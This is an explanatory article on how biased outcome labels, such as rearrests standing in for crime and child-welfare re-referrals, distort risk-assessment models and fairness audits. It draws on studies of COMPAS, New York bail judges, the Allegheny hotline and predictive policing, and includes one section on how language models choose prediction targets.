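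Prior arrests are among the most common inputs to court tools, and the policing that affects the label can affect them too. Suppose two men each commit ten offences, and police arrest one six times and the other four times. If both later reoffend at the same rate and policing does not change, the man with six prior arrests is more likely to be rearrested. A model that gives him a higher score will look accurate when developers test it on rearrests, even though he is no more likely to reoffend.

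Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, in the version of their paper published in 2024, built a small model of this process. Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ are past and future criminal behaviour, and R₀ and R₁ are past and future arrests. (They use A for arrests, which here stands for a person's group.) Each variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The equations are

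B₀ = βZ + noise, B₁ = βZ + noise,

R₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise, R₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise.

The number α measures the effect of enforcement on arrests, γ the effect of behaviour on arrests, and β the relationship between neighbourhood and behaviour. A fourth number, δ, measures how much a person's behaviour persists over time for reasons other than the neighbourhood.

When the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, so that β = 0, the appendix in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues implies that the correlation between past and future arrests is

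α² + γ²δ.

The α² term comes entirely from the person living under the same policing in both periods, and only the γ²δ term comes from persistent behaviour. In the simulation, α, γ and δ are all 0.4, so the two terms add up to 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224. Policing therefore accounts for more than 70% of the apparent power of past arrests to predict future arrests.

The correlation between past arrests and future *behaviour* is γδ, or 0.16, which is the right weight for predicting behaviour. A model trained on rearrests will instead give past arrests a weight of 0.224, which is 40% too high. These numbers are only illustrative, since the researchers chose 0.4 for convenience and nobody knows the real values. But the model will give past arrests too much weight whenever α² is larger than γδ(1 − γ).

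The usual correction for biased inputs is to give a prior arrest less weight in some groups, but this fails here because the outcome is biased too. Corbett-Davies and Goel relate errors in inputs to *subgroup validity*, meaning that a feature is equally predictive in every group. Researchers cannot use rearrest data to check whether this holds for reoffending, because a prior arrest might predict rearrest equally well in two neighbourhoods but predict new crimes much better in one of them.

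In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) raised the same concern about medicine. They pointed out that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and warned that algorithms could magnify existing errors as well as reproduce them. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports a bias in the COMPAS data that the algorithm amplifies. Earlier studies of arrests found a similar bias using other measures of crime, and the paper considers this similarity strong but not conclusive evidence that racial bias in arrests is the source.

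A cutoff can magnify a tool's bias. If an error in the labels creates an 8-point gap, so that North's residents score 24% and South's score 16%, a court that flags everyone above 20% will flag all of North and nobody in South, a gap of 100 percentage points.

Developers sometimes respond by removing the most doubtful inputs. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) describes a tool that uses no predictors based on prior arrests for less serious crimes, because of concerns about police discretion. But one of the outcomes it predicts is a new arrest for a nonviolent crime, so much of that discretion still affects the label. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) suggests discounting arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest probably varies a lot between groups. Discounting these arrests would do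 more good if developers did it in the outcome as well as the inputs.

### When leaving out a fact improves predictions

It seems clear that a court should know how heavily a neighbourhood is policed when it interprets an arrest record, because a person can use that knowledge to estimate how many offences the arrests reflect. If police catch 60% of offences in North and 40% in South, six arrests suggest about ten offences in North and fifteen in South. Between two people with six arrests each, the one from North has probably offended less, and may be less likely to offend in future.

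A model trained on rearrests instead raises the score of the person from North, because people there are more likely to be rearrested. Adding the neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction of rearrest but can worsen the prediction of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use this argument against the "kitchen sink" approach of giving a model every available feature and letting training determine which ones matter.

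They prove a general theorem. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the extra ones. The simple model predicts E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for people with features X. The complex model predicts Ŷ = E[Y | X, Z]. Comparing each model's mean squared error (MSE) on the true outcome Y* gives

MSE(complex) − MSE(simple) = E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2E[Cov(Ŷ, Y* | X)].

The variance term measures how much the extra features spread out the predictions for people who are alike on X. It is never negative, so any such spread adds to the error. The covariance term measures whether the extra features move predictions in the right direction, towards higher scores for people who really are more likely to offend. If the average covariance is zero or negative, the extra features can only make the model worse at predicting the true outcome.

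A simpler rule applies when Z is a single feature and the model is linear in it. Developers should leave Z out if the average values of Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs, meaning that among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the recorded outcome Y and negatively correlated with the true outcome Y*, or the reverse. In the arrest model, neighbourhood enforcement always has a positive covariance with future arrests among people with equal past arrests. When β = 0, its covariance with future behaviour is −αγδ, which is negative. The signs differ because, as with North and South, more enforcement implies less past offending among people with equal arrest records.

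Adding the neighbourhood can make a model less accurate than a forecast that uses no information about individuals and gives everyone the average. With β = 0 and the other values at 0.4, the equations give a mean squared error of about 1.14 for the complex model and 0.98 for the simple model, compared with 1 for the average forecast.

Opposite signs are enough to justify leaving a feature out, but they are not necessary. By the equation for the arrest model, the simple model is better until the covariance of Z with true behaviour exceeds half its covariance with arrests. With the earlier values, that happens when β reaches roughly 0.38, which is almost as large as the effect of enforcement on arrests. Omitting the neighbourhood can therefore help even if people in heavily policed areas offend somewhat more.

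The theorem does not support leaving out features as a general rule. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that if the recorded outcome differs from the true one only by independent random error, adding features does not make predictions of the true outcome worse on average. Removing the neighbourhood also does not correct the bias in prior arrests, which the simple model in the example still relies on 40% too heavily.

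### Testing the theorem

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on real rearrests. The simple model used age and the number of past arrests. The complex one also used whether the current arrest took place in a "high policing" area, which they defined as a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

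Nobody knew which of these people had gone on to commit a crime, so the researchers simulated the true outcomes. They assumed that the log-odds of a new offence were

−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ,

where Z is 1 for a high-policing area and 0 otherwise, and they varied ρ from −2 to 2. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests outside such an area, this gives a 43% chance of reoffending. For the same person in a high-policing area, it gives 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is 1.

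The simple model had the higher AUC on the simulated outcomes when ρ was negative, and the complex model did when ρ was sufficiently positive. The choice of features can therefore depend on ρ, which arrest data do not contain. The simulation is not evidence that leaving out the neighbourhood would have predicted real crimes better in that county. Someone who thinks police make many arrests in a district because it has more crime would expect a positive ρ. The definition of "high policing" allows for this, since a district can have many arrests either because police catch a larger share of offenders or because it has more offenders.

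The health-care test comes closer to measuring the true outcome. It uses public data from the study of a tool that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. The researchers trained both models to predict future costs. The complex model used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, while the simple model used 128, all about current health. The researchers then checked how many of each model's highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

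The simple model found more of these high-needs patients however many places the care programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending helped predict future spending partly because some patients had better access to care, so leaving it out made the score depend more on illness. To protect privacy, the public data are an artificial copy designed to preserve the relationships in the real records. The measure of need also misses some illness, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If Black patients who are ill are less likely to be diagnosed, the measure undercounts their needs.

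Isley and colleagues found the same pattern in their admissions experiment. They built a model from 396 measures that admissions officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendations. Adding the full text representation made the model better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the original ones. This result depends on the officers having based their scores almost entirely on these measures. Courts have no comparably complete list of legitimate predictors of crime. The obvious entry would be a person's past offences, but courts have only a record of arrests and convictions.

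### Why more records do not cure the error

With more cases, a model's estimate gets closer to d × p, the detection rate times the true risk, rather than to p. A model trained on a small sample might rank Dale and Ray correctly by luck, but one trained on millions of cases would almost certainly rank them in the wrong order.

Menon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a method that learns to classify people correctly by faulty labels will also classify them correctly by the true ones, given enough data. Among people with the same features, those who reoffended and those who did not must be equally likely to be mislabeled, and that likelihood must be below 50%. If police missed 30% of the reoffenders in such a group, they would also have to wrongly arrest 30% of the people in it who had not reoffended. The result also applies only to a cutoff of 50%. At any other cutoff, the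 correct decision depends on knowing the error rate, and courts often treat people with a much lower chance of rearrest as high risk.

In the census experiment by Li and colleagues, more data made models less fair when measured against the simulated outcome but fairer when measured against the recorded one. The researchers first trained the models on data from five women and five men, then added one person at a time, up to 200. They compared five ways of choosing whom to add, three of them designed to reduce differences between groups.

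Some of these methods identify the group for which the model is less accurate and collect more data on it. That group was men when accuracy was measured against recorded incomes. Few women in the data had a recorded income above $50,000, so a model could usually match the record by predicting a low income for a woman. But the model was less accurate for women when measured against the simulated outcome, so a developer who relied on the records would have collected more data on the wrong group.

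Recorded income was also a poor guide for choosing between methods, since the method that looked fairest by that measure was the least fair by the simulated outcome. Li and colleagues found the same problems in a set of 1,471 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not, where some labellers were more likely to misjudge tweets in African American English. The labelling errors were real, but the researchers deliberately used the most biased labeller for each tweet and treated an earlier set of labels as the truth. Their experiments show what can go wrong in a bad case, and they say that collecting data is not inherently unproductive.

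Adding more people from a disadvantaged group is another common proposal. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately gave an unfavourable label to a fifth of the people in such groups who should have had a favourable one. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the group out of the training data then produced a smaller gap than including it. Only one of the six differences was larger than its standard deviation, so the results are weak evidence for leaving anyone out, but better evidence that including more people does little good when their labels are wrong.

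Following each person for longer can reduce label bias somewhat. Police have more chances to catch someone who offends repeatedly, so unequal policing distorts that person's label less than the label of someone who offends once. Adding more people to the data does not have this effect. But longer follow-up helps only with people who keep offending, and a court deciding on pretrial release needs a prediction for the next few months.

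A little data on the true outcome can be more useful than many more arrest records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a subset of people where possible. Even if the subset is too small to train a model, developers could use it to check which features improve predictions of the true outcome.

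## When the agency's own decision hides, changes or produces the outcome

In practice, a court or agency acts before it sees what people do, which the examples so far have left out. A judge who detains a defendant prevents any rearrest, an agency that helps a family may prevent the harm it feared, and a police department that sends more patrols to a street will make more arrests there. The kind of decision a tool is supposed to inform has therefore already shaped the data that developers train it on.

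### Outcomes nobody can see

When a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether that person would have been rearrested if released. This is the problem of selective labels. If a developer records the missing outcome as "no rearrest", the model will predict low risk for the people judges considered most dangerous. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes earlier bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

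An agency's screening decisions can make much of its data unsuitable for training a model. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe building the second version of Allegheny County's hotline tool, which predicts placement outside the home within two years. They collected 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one referral, but trained the model on only the 45,801 (56%) in which staff had screened in the referral for investigation. Agencies rarely remove a child without investigating first, so in the other 36,410 records "no placement" would often have meant only that nobody had visited the family.

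Leaving those records out avoids counting unexamined children as safe. But the county scores every new call, including the kinds that staff used to screen out. The developers used 13,577 of the investigated records to measure how well the model predicts placement, which cannot show how well it works for the kinds of calls that were screened out.

*Man and machine* (2026) explains why people with missing outcomes can't be assumed to behave like others with the same recorded features if judges also act on facts missing from the data. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Relatives come to court to vouch for 50 of them, who would have a 20% chance of rearrest if released. The other 50 would have a 40% chance. A judge releases everyone in the first group and ten people in the second. About 14 of the 60 released defendants, or 23%, are rearrested. Applying that rate to the 40 in jail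 would understate their risk, which is 40%.

At the hotline, a model trained on investigated families could instead overstate the risk of families whose calls staff screened out. This would happen if staff screened in the calls that sounded worse, because the families they screened out would then be safer than investigated families with the same features.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes one way to fill in missing outcomes, which De-Arteaga and co-authors proposed. When decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the developer assumes that the outcome would have been negative. At a hotline, that would mean entering "no harm" for calls that nearly all staff would screen out. This may be reasonable for obvious pranks, but if staff share a blind spot, the developer will record "no harm" for calls they were wrong to screen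 out.

### Learning from lenient judges

Another approach uses differences in how officials decide similar cases. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) covers 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The 268 bail judges in the sample rotated through shifts, so judges in the same courtroom at similar times saw similar defendants, but some released many more than others. "Misconduct" in the study means a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

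The researchers used the same method as the Michigan study of child removals. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and fitted a curve for each race. They then extended each curve to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants of that race.

| New York City defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 77% | 70% |
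| Misconduct among those released | 27% | 33% |
| Misconduct if all were released: lowest possible | 20% | 23% |
| Misconduct if all were released: highest possible | 44% | 54% |
| Misconduct if all were released: judge comparison | 35% | 44% |
| Implied misconduct among those detained | 61% | 67% |

The lowest possible figures come from assuming that no detained person would have missed court or been rearrested, and the highest from assuming that all of them would have. Without further assumptions, any figure in between is consistent with the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains only a range when judges see more than the data contain. It gets a single answer by assuming that the recorded features account for who has a missing outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of release.

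The last row of the table is calculated by subtraction from the other rows and depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line gives estimates of 34% for all white defendants and 40% for all Black defendants, which implies misconduct rates of about 58% and 55% among those detained. The judge comparison is therefore much better at estimating a group's average than at showing which detained group is riskier.

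Arnold and colleagues checked the method on misconduct rates predicted from defendants' records, which they could calculate for everyone. Extending the curves came close to the true averages of these predicted rates. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test whether the method works when judges respond to things outside the record. The method also assumes that a bail judge affects misconduct only by deciding who goes free.

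Missing outcomes may matter more for some purposes than others. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021), the same three researchers trained a model on released defendants and used it to recommend whom to release. Among people with equal potential for misconduct, it recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants. The gap was only 1.2 points smaller when calculated from released defendants alone.

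The effect on accuracy was larger. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) corrected a model for the missing outcomes and adjusted its inputs for racial differences among people with equal misconduct potential. The resulting model's mean squared error was 12.1% lower than a conventional model's. They attribute the improvement to the correction for missing outcomes.

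### Outcomes that help has changed

An investigation can also change what happens to a family. Suppose T is 1 if hotline staff screen a referral in and 0 if they screen it out. Y(1) is the outcome that the records would show if staff screened it in, and Y(0) is the outcome they would show if staff screened it out. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. Nobody sees both for the same referral, because the recorded outcome is

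Y = T × Y(1) + (1 − T) × Y(0).

A worker deciding whether to investigate wants to know the risk without an investigation, which is P(Y(0) = 1 | X). An ordinary model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the risk under the mix of decisions staff made in the past.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) estimates that 25% of referrals in Allegheny County were followed by another within six months, and that the rate would have been 30% if staff had screened out every call and 20% if they had screened in every call. An ordinary model, trained to predict the recorded outcome, therefore underestimates the risk without an investigation by about five percentage points on average.

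The error can be much larger for families whom staff usually investigate. Consider two invented kinds of family.

| | Usually investigated | Rarely investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Share of referrals screened in | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of re-referral if screened out | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of re-referral if screened in | 20% | 15% |
| Re-referral rate in the records | 22% | 24% |

A model trained on these records would rank the families that are usually investigated as slightly safer, although their risk without an investigation is much higher. If staff followed its scores, they would stop investigating the families that investigations had helped most.

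### Predicting the outcome without intervention

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, proposed training the model only on referrals that staff had screened out. Their recorded outcomes are Y(0), so the model learns from cases in which nobody investigated. Applying it to all referrals requires three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision staff made, and investigating one family does not change another family's outcome.
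- *Exchangeability*: among referrals with the same recorded features, staff's decisions are unrelated to what would happen without an investigation.
- *Positivity*: every kind of referral has some chance of being screened out.

Positivity fails for allegations so serious that staff always investigate. The researchers suggest leaving these cases out, since nobody needs a score to decide them. Exchangeability is the hardest to defend because it cannot be tested with the data. The researchers think it is plausible here because the county records most of what screeners use, including their own ratings of risk and danger.

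Testing the model is also difficult. Recorded outcomes make a good model look bad, because it will seem to overestimate the risk of every family that an investigation helped. Testing it only on screened-out referrals leaves out the families that staff worried about most. Coston and colleagues instead estimated the outcome without investigation for every referral as

s₀(x) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(x))] × (Y − s₀(x)),

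where s₀(x) is the predicted risk if staff screen the referral out and π(x) is the estimated chance that they screen it in. For investigated referrals, only the prediction remains. For the others, the formula adds the prediction's error, with more weight on kinds of referral that staff rarely screen out. If staff screen out one in five referrals of some kind, the errors on those count five times, standing in for the four in five that staff investigated. The method is *doubly robust*, meaning that its averages are right in large samples if either the risk model or the model of staff decisions is right.

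The researchers first tried this on 100,000 simulated cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. The usual test against recorded outcomes would have led them to choose the wrong model, while the doubly robust test came closest to the truth. The simulated intervention removed an unrealistic 90% of the risk, so the difference between the tests was probably larger than it would be in a real agency.

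They then used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline. In the doubly robust test, the ordinary model underestimated the risk of re-referral if a call was not investigated, for both Black and white children, while the model trained on screened-out calls was well calibrated for both. Nobody knows the true Y(0) for investigated families, so the researchers also compared the scores with what caseworkers later did. The ordinary model's scores had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting placement, slightly worse than chance, and the new model's had 0.62. If the county screened in the highest-scoring half of calls, the ordinary model would miss nearly half of the children the agency had placed outside the home, and the new model would miss 27%.

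The Michigan study found that placement is an imperfect record of danger, and an AUC of 0.62 is modest. But the ordinary model may have done so badly because it was trained on re-referrals. A child in foster care may be less likely to be reported again, so such a model could score the kinds of children agencies remove as low risk.

Exchangeability can fail even when the county records everything relevant. Hotline staff hear the whole call, but Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, explain that the scoring software could not analyse speech or text quickly enough to use it. If staff investigate the calls that sound worse, the calls they screen out are safer than average among calls with the same other features, so a model trained only on screened-out calls will underestimate risk. In the paper's simplest solution, developers first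 predict the outcome from everything on file, including the call, and then train a second model to reproduce those predictions from the features available when the tool runs. This method cannot account for anything that staff noticed but nobody recorded.

The county's placement model cannot use this approach because it estimates the chance of removal after an investigation, and placement is a meaningful outcome only for investigated families. If services keep a family together, the correct label is "no placement", which trains the model to give similar families low scores. A hotline worker could then read a low score as a reason not to investigate, although the earlier families might have been safe only because the agency stepped in.

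### What language models choose to predict

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code, so Zhang and Coston tested whether the models would choose the right outcome to predict. They gave 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models a description of a data set, ten example rows and a request for a predictive model. In the child-welfare version, they asked for a model of re-referral to inform future screening decisions. They mentioned that investigated families had received services, but not that this could distort the outcomes.

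None of the 169 usable child-welfare answers from the first six models, tested in August 2026, estimated what the risk would be without an investigation. Among five newer models tested in September, 34 of 150 answers (23%) did. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of those, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote seven, and the other three models wrote three combined. The newer models did much better on a job-training problem, at 78%, and the researchers suspect this is because its data set is famous in research on cause and effect.

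Many of the newer models identified the problem but did not fix it. In 86 of the 150 child-welfare answers, the models mentioned in the explanation that investigations affect outcomes but did not account for this in the code. In 63 of those answers, they warned that the code did not predict the risk without intervention. Someone who ran the code without reading the explanation carefully would miss the problem.

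The request was ambiguous because it literally asked for a model of recorded re-referrals, so an answer that provided one had followed the instruction. Adding a little context greatly improved the answers. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how investigations might affect outcomes and how staff would use the scores, nearly all the newer models' answers were right, compared with about half of the older models'. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, at least 99% of answers were right in both groups.

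When told to train only on screened-out cases, the newer models named any assumption behind that procedure in just 36% of their child-welfare answers, leaving the analyst to identify the assumptions in the rest. The researchers used synthetic child-welfare records and judged the code without running it, so their results cover the choice of outcome, not how well the resulting tools would work.

### Records that patrols create

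Helping a family can change whether a child comes to harm, and sending police to a street changes whether anyone records an offence there. If those records then determine where police go next, the detection rate can keep rising where it was already high.

The best-known demonstration is a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, to Oakland's police records of drug crime. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), the algorithm picked out mostly Black neighbourhoods as hotspots, and new arrests there would become training data for the next predictions. The simulation does not show how any police department used the software.

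Suppose two neighbourhoods, North and South, have equal crime, but police start with 60 recorded crimes in North and 40 in South. Each day they send their only patrol to the neighbourhood with more recorded crimes, so South never gets a patrol. Only crimes the patrol finds enter the data. After 100 more recorded crimes, North has 160 of the 200, or 80%. After 900 more, it has 96%.

A less extreme rule would send patrols in proportion to past records. North would then get about 60% of patrols and produce about 60% of new records, so on average the false gap would stay the same. If North had even slightly more crime than South, its share of the records would eventually approach 100%.

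Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a mathematical model to prove why such loops occur and showed that changing the data given to the software can prevent them. In the proportional example, police could divide each neighbourhood's new records by its share of patrols. If North had 60 new records from 60% of patrols and South had 40 from 40%, both would come to 100. This would not work under the first rule, because South had no patrols and so no new records to adjust. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, but Ensign and colleagues found that they do not remove it.

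Later evidence partly supports the idea of a feedback loop. Traffic police in the ten-city speeding study concentrated their stops in small areas, which such a loop would require. But drug arrests in Chicago fell sharply while drug use stayed flat, so past records do not inevitably lead a police department to make more and more arrests.

A similar loop is possible in child welfare. The Allegheny tool uses a family's earlier child-welfare records, so an investigation adds to the records it will use on the next call. Caseworkers who visit a home may also notice things that lead to another report. But the Allegheny estimates show re-referrals falling from 30% to 20% after an investigation, which suggests that this extra scrutiny is not the main effect. Services may have made children safer, or parents may have started avoiding the teachers and doctors who could report them. Re-referral data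 alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### The label that remains

Suppose a developer solves the first two problems completely and knows what the records would show for every family if nobody investigated. If there are no false reports, that is still a detection rate times the true risk:

P(Y(0) = 1 | x) = d₀(x) × P(Y*(0) = 1 | x),

where Y*(0) is whether the child would come to harm without an investigation, and d₀(x) is the chance that someone would report it. A few researchers have developed methods that deal with treatment effects and measurement errors together, but those methods need information about the errors from somewhere else.

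The New York estimates have the same limitation. The judge comparison puts misconduct at 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.26. If misconduct consisted only of rearrests, the two groups could have offended at the same rate, with police catching 50% of white offenders and 63% of Black offenders. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that if police are more likely to rearrest Black defendants who commit new crimes, their method overstates Black defendants' relative risk and understates how unequally judges treat the two groups.

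They call that assumption about police plausible, and for drug offences the survey evidence supports it. For robberies and assaults known to police, however, arrest rates were lower for Black offenders, which would bias the results in the opposite direction. The researchers found a similar disparity in release decisions when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on policing. New York law also required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. Both points strengthen their conclusion about judges, but a model trained on rearrests still does not predict crime.

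## How biased labels mislead fairness audits

An auditor who checks a tool against rearrests uses the same kind of record that developers trained it on. If police catch reoffenders at different rates in two groups, the auditor can find a bias the tool does not have or miss one it does have.

### A fair tool that fails its audit

Suppose a court tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and the tool flags 500, 300 of whom reoffend. The tool therefore treats the groups alike. In both, the positive predictive value is 60%, the false positive rate is 33% (200 of the 600 people who do not reoffend) and the false negative rate is 25% (100 of the 400 who do).

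Now suppose police arrest 75% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them, and the auditor has only these arrests to measure reoffending.

| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 225 | 150 |
| Flagged, no rearrest | 275 | 350 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 75 | 50 |
| Not flagged, no rearrest | 425 | 450 |
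| Positive predictive value | 45% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 44% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |

Two of the three measures make the tool look too harsh on the lightly policed group. That group has 75 more apparent false alarms, all of them reoffenders whom the police missed.

The false negative rate stays at 25% because it is calculated only among people who were rearrested. Within each group, police caught flagged and unflagged reoffenders at the same rate, so a quarter of those arrested had no flag, the same share as among all reoffenders.

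This measure is less dependable in practice because frequent offenders tend to have higher scores and more chances to be caught. If police caught 80% of flagged reoffenders and 40% of unflagged ones, they would arrest 240 flagged and 40 unflagged people, and the false negative rate would appear to be 14%. False arrests also change the measured rate. If police in the heavily policed group also wrongly arrested 5% of people who committed no offence, the rate there would rise to 29%.

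An auditor who tried to repair this tool could make it unfair. The recorded predictive value is the true predictive value times the detection rate, so raising it to 45% in the lightly policed group would require that 90% of the people flagged there reoffend. In the other group, 60% would be enough. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* warns that developers who use only rearrest data to reduce a tool's bias may increase its bias as a predictor of new offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that estimates of how much accuracy a court gives up for fairness have a similar weakness if they treat rearrest as the true outcome.

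### An unfair tool that passes

A calibration test can also miss a real difference in risk between groups. Suppose a score of 0.3 is calibrated to rearrest, meaning police rearrest 30 of every 100 people with that score in each group. If police detect 75% of reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 50% in the lightly policed one, those 30 arrests imply 40 reoffenders in the first group and 60 in the second. A judge who treats everyone with this score alike is treating a 40% risk the same as a 60% risk.

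When detection rates differ among people with the same score, the score cannot be calibrated to both rearrest and reoffending, unless nobody with that score reoffends. An auditor therefore has to decide which of the two outcomes matters before interpreting a calibration test.

Many writers still skip that decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) repeats ProPublica's false positive rates as figures for defendants "who did not reoffend within two years", though the data cover only new arrests. Auditors also still use the COMPAS data to demonstrate new methods. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to them procedures that limit, among other things, how often an auditor wrongly declares that a disparity exceeds a set tolerance. Such methods address errors due to chance, so they can make an auditor more certain of a gap in rearrest without making the gap a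 better guide to offending.

### Putting limits on the error

Nobody can list the people who reoffended without being caught, but auditors can ask how many there would have to be to overturn an audit's finding. Fogliato and colleagues developed a way to do this in their 2020 paper on noisy labels. Their method is a *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a conclusion changes when an assumption changes.

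The central quantity, α, is the share of a group who are hidden recidivists, meaning people who reoffended without a recorded rearrest. If α is 0.05, the group has 50 hidden recidivists per 1,000 people. α is the sum of α₁, the part who were flagged, and α₀, the part who were not.

Write p₀₁ for the share of the group with no rearrest (0) and a flag (1), and define p₀₀, p₁₀ and p₁₁ in the same way. Correcting the record moves each hidden recidivist from "no rearrest" to "reoffended" and leaves the flag as it was. The true rates are therefore

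FPR* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α),

FNR* = (p₁₀ + α₀) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α),

PPV* = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁).

The analyst picks a value of α but does not know how much of it is α₁. Setting α₁ to zero and then to α gives the lowest and highest possible values of each rate, provided the group has enough people in each cell.

The main analysis assumes that there are no false arrests and that the data record every Black defendant who reoffends, so all the hidden recidivists are white. Fogliato and colleagues call the second assumption implausible too. They suggest reading α as the *extra* share of hidden recidivists among white defendants compared with Black defendants. This reading would fit drug offences, where surveys suggest police catch Black offenders more often.

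The limits apply to each group separately, so the method also works when both groups have hidden recidivists. But the analyst then has to make assumptions about four unknown numbers (the flagged and unflagged hidden recidivists in each group), and the gap between the groups could be in either direction.

### COMPAS if offending were equal

In ProPublica's data, the rearrest rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the two groups really reoffended equally often, α for white defendants would be 0.12, or about 296 of the 2,454 defendants. The table applies the formulas to ProPublica's counts under three assumptions about how many of those 296 people COMPAS had flagged. The middle assumption, 52%, is the share of rearrested white defendants that COMPAS flagged.

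| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White, no hidden recidivists flagged | White, 52% flagged | White, all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 29% | 16% | 4% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 60% | 48% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% | 77% | 94% |

Even under the extreme assumptions, white defendants still have a much lower false positive rate than Black defendants and a higher false negative rate. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that the racial gap in errors is a harmless by-product of different reoffending rates. The defence draws on mathematical work from the original dispute, which showed that unequal base rates lead to unequal error rates. If base rates were the whole explanation, the gap should disappear when both groups reoffend at the same rate.

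COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. Even if both groups reoffended equally often, the scores would stay the same, so the groups' error rates would still have to differ.

Most of the gaps would grow. The gap in false positive rates would widen if COMPAS had flagged at least 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the gap in false negative rates would widen if it had flagged no more than 52%. At least one of these two error-rate gaps must therefore widen, and both would widen if the share were between 23% and 52%. If COMPAS had flagged more than about 22% of the hidden recidivists, the gap in predictive value would be larger than the recorded one and in the opposite direction.

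Fogliato and colleagues think the tool is unlikely to have flagged hidden recidivists more readily than recorded ones. If they are right, the true gap in false negative rates is at least as wide as the recorded gap.

The AUC becomes much less informative. On the full ten-point scale it is about 0.69 for both races, which Northpointe had cited as evidence of equal accuracy. The AUC for white defendants could range from 0.63 to 0.76 with α at 0.05, and from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84 with α at 0.12.

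Another experiment in the same paper qualifies the warning about repairing tools with rearrest data. The researchers trained two models on the COMPAS data using methods that bring recorded error rates closer together across races. With α above 0.08, the true error rates of those two models could be equal across races. No arrangement of hidden recidivists would equalise the true error rates of an ordinary model, or of COMPAS with a stricter cutoff, at any α up to 0.2. So if the extra hidden recidivists are white, equalising recorded errors may bring a tool like COMPAS closer to fairness, whereas in the worked audit it would make an already fair tool unfair. An auditor cannot tell from the rearrest data alone which case applies.

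### How few people can upset calibration

Northpointe's strongest argument was that a score meant the same thing for both races, and the rearrest data support it. Fogliato and colleagues used a chi-squared test to compare the two races' rearrest rates at each of the ten score levels and found that the differences were no larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.49).

That result would reverse if 20 white defendants with a score of 8, fewer than 1% of all white defendants, had unrecorded reoffenses. The researchers chose a score of 8 because the recorded rates for the two races were already furthest apart there.

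So many missed arrests at a single score would be an odd coincidence. The researchers therefore limited the hidden recidivists at each score to at most a tenth of the number of white defendants rearrested at that score. The number needed rose only to 30, with 12 at a score of 6 and nine each at scores of 7 and 8.

The test result is fragile, as these small numbers show, and a tool can fail the test without being seriously miscalibrated. A few people can change the result of a significance test from pass to fail, or the reverse, with little effect on what a score means to a judge.

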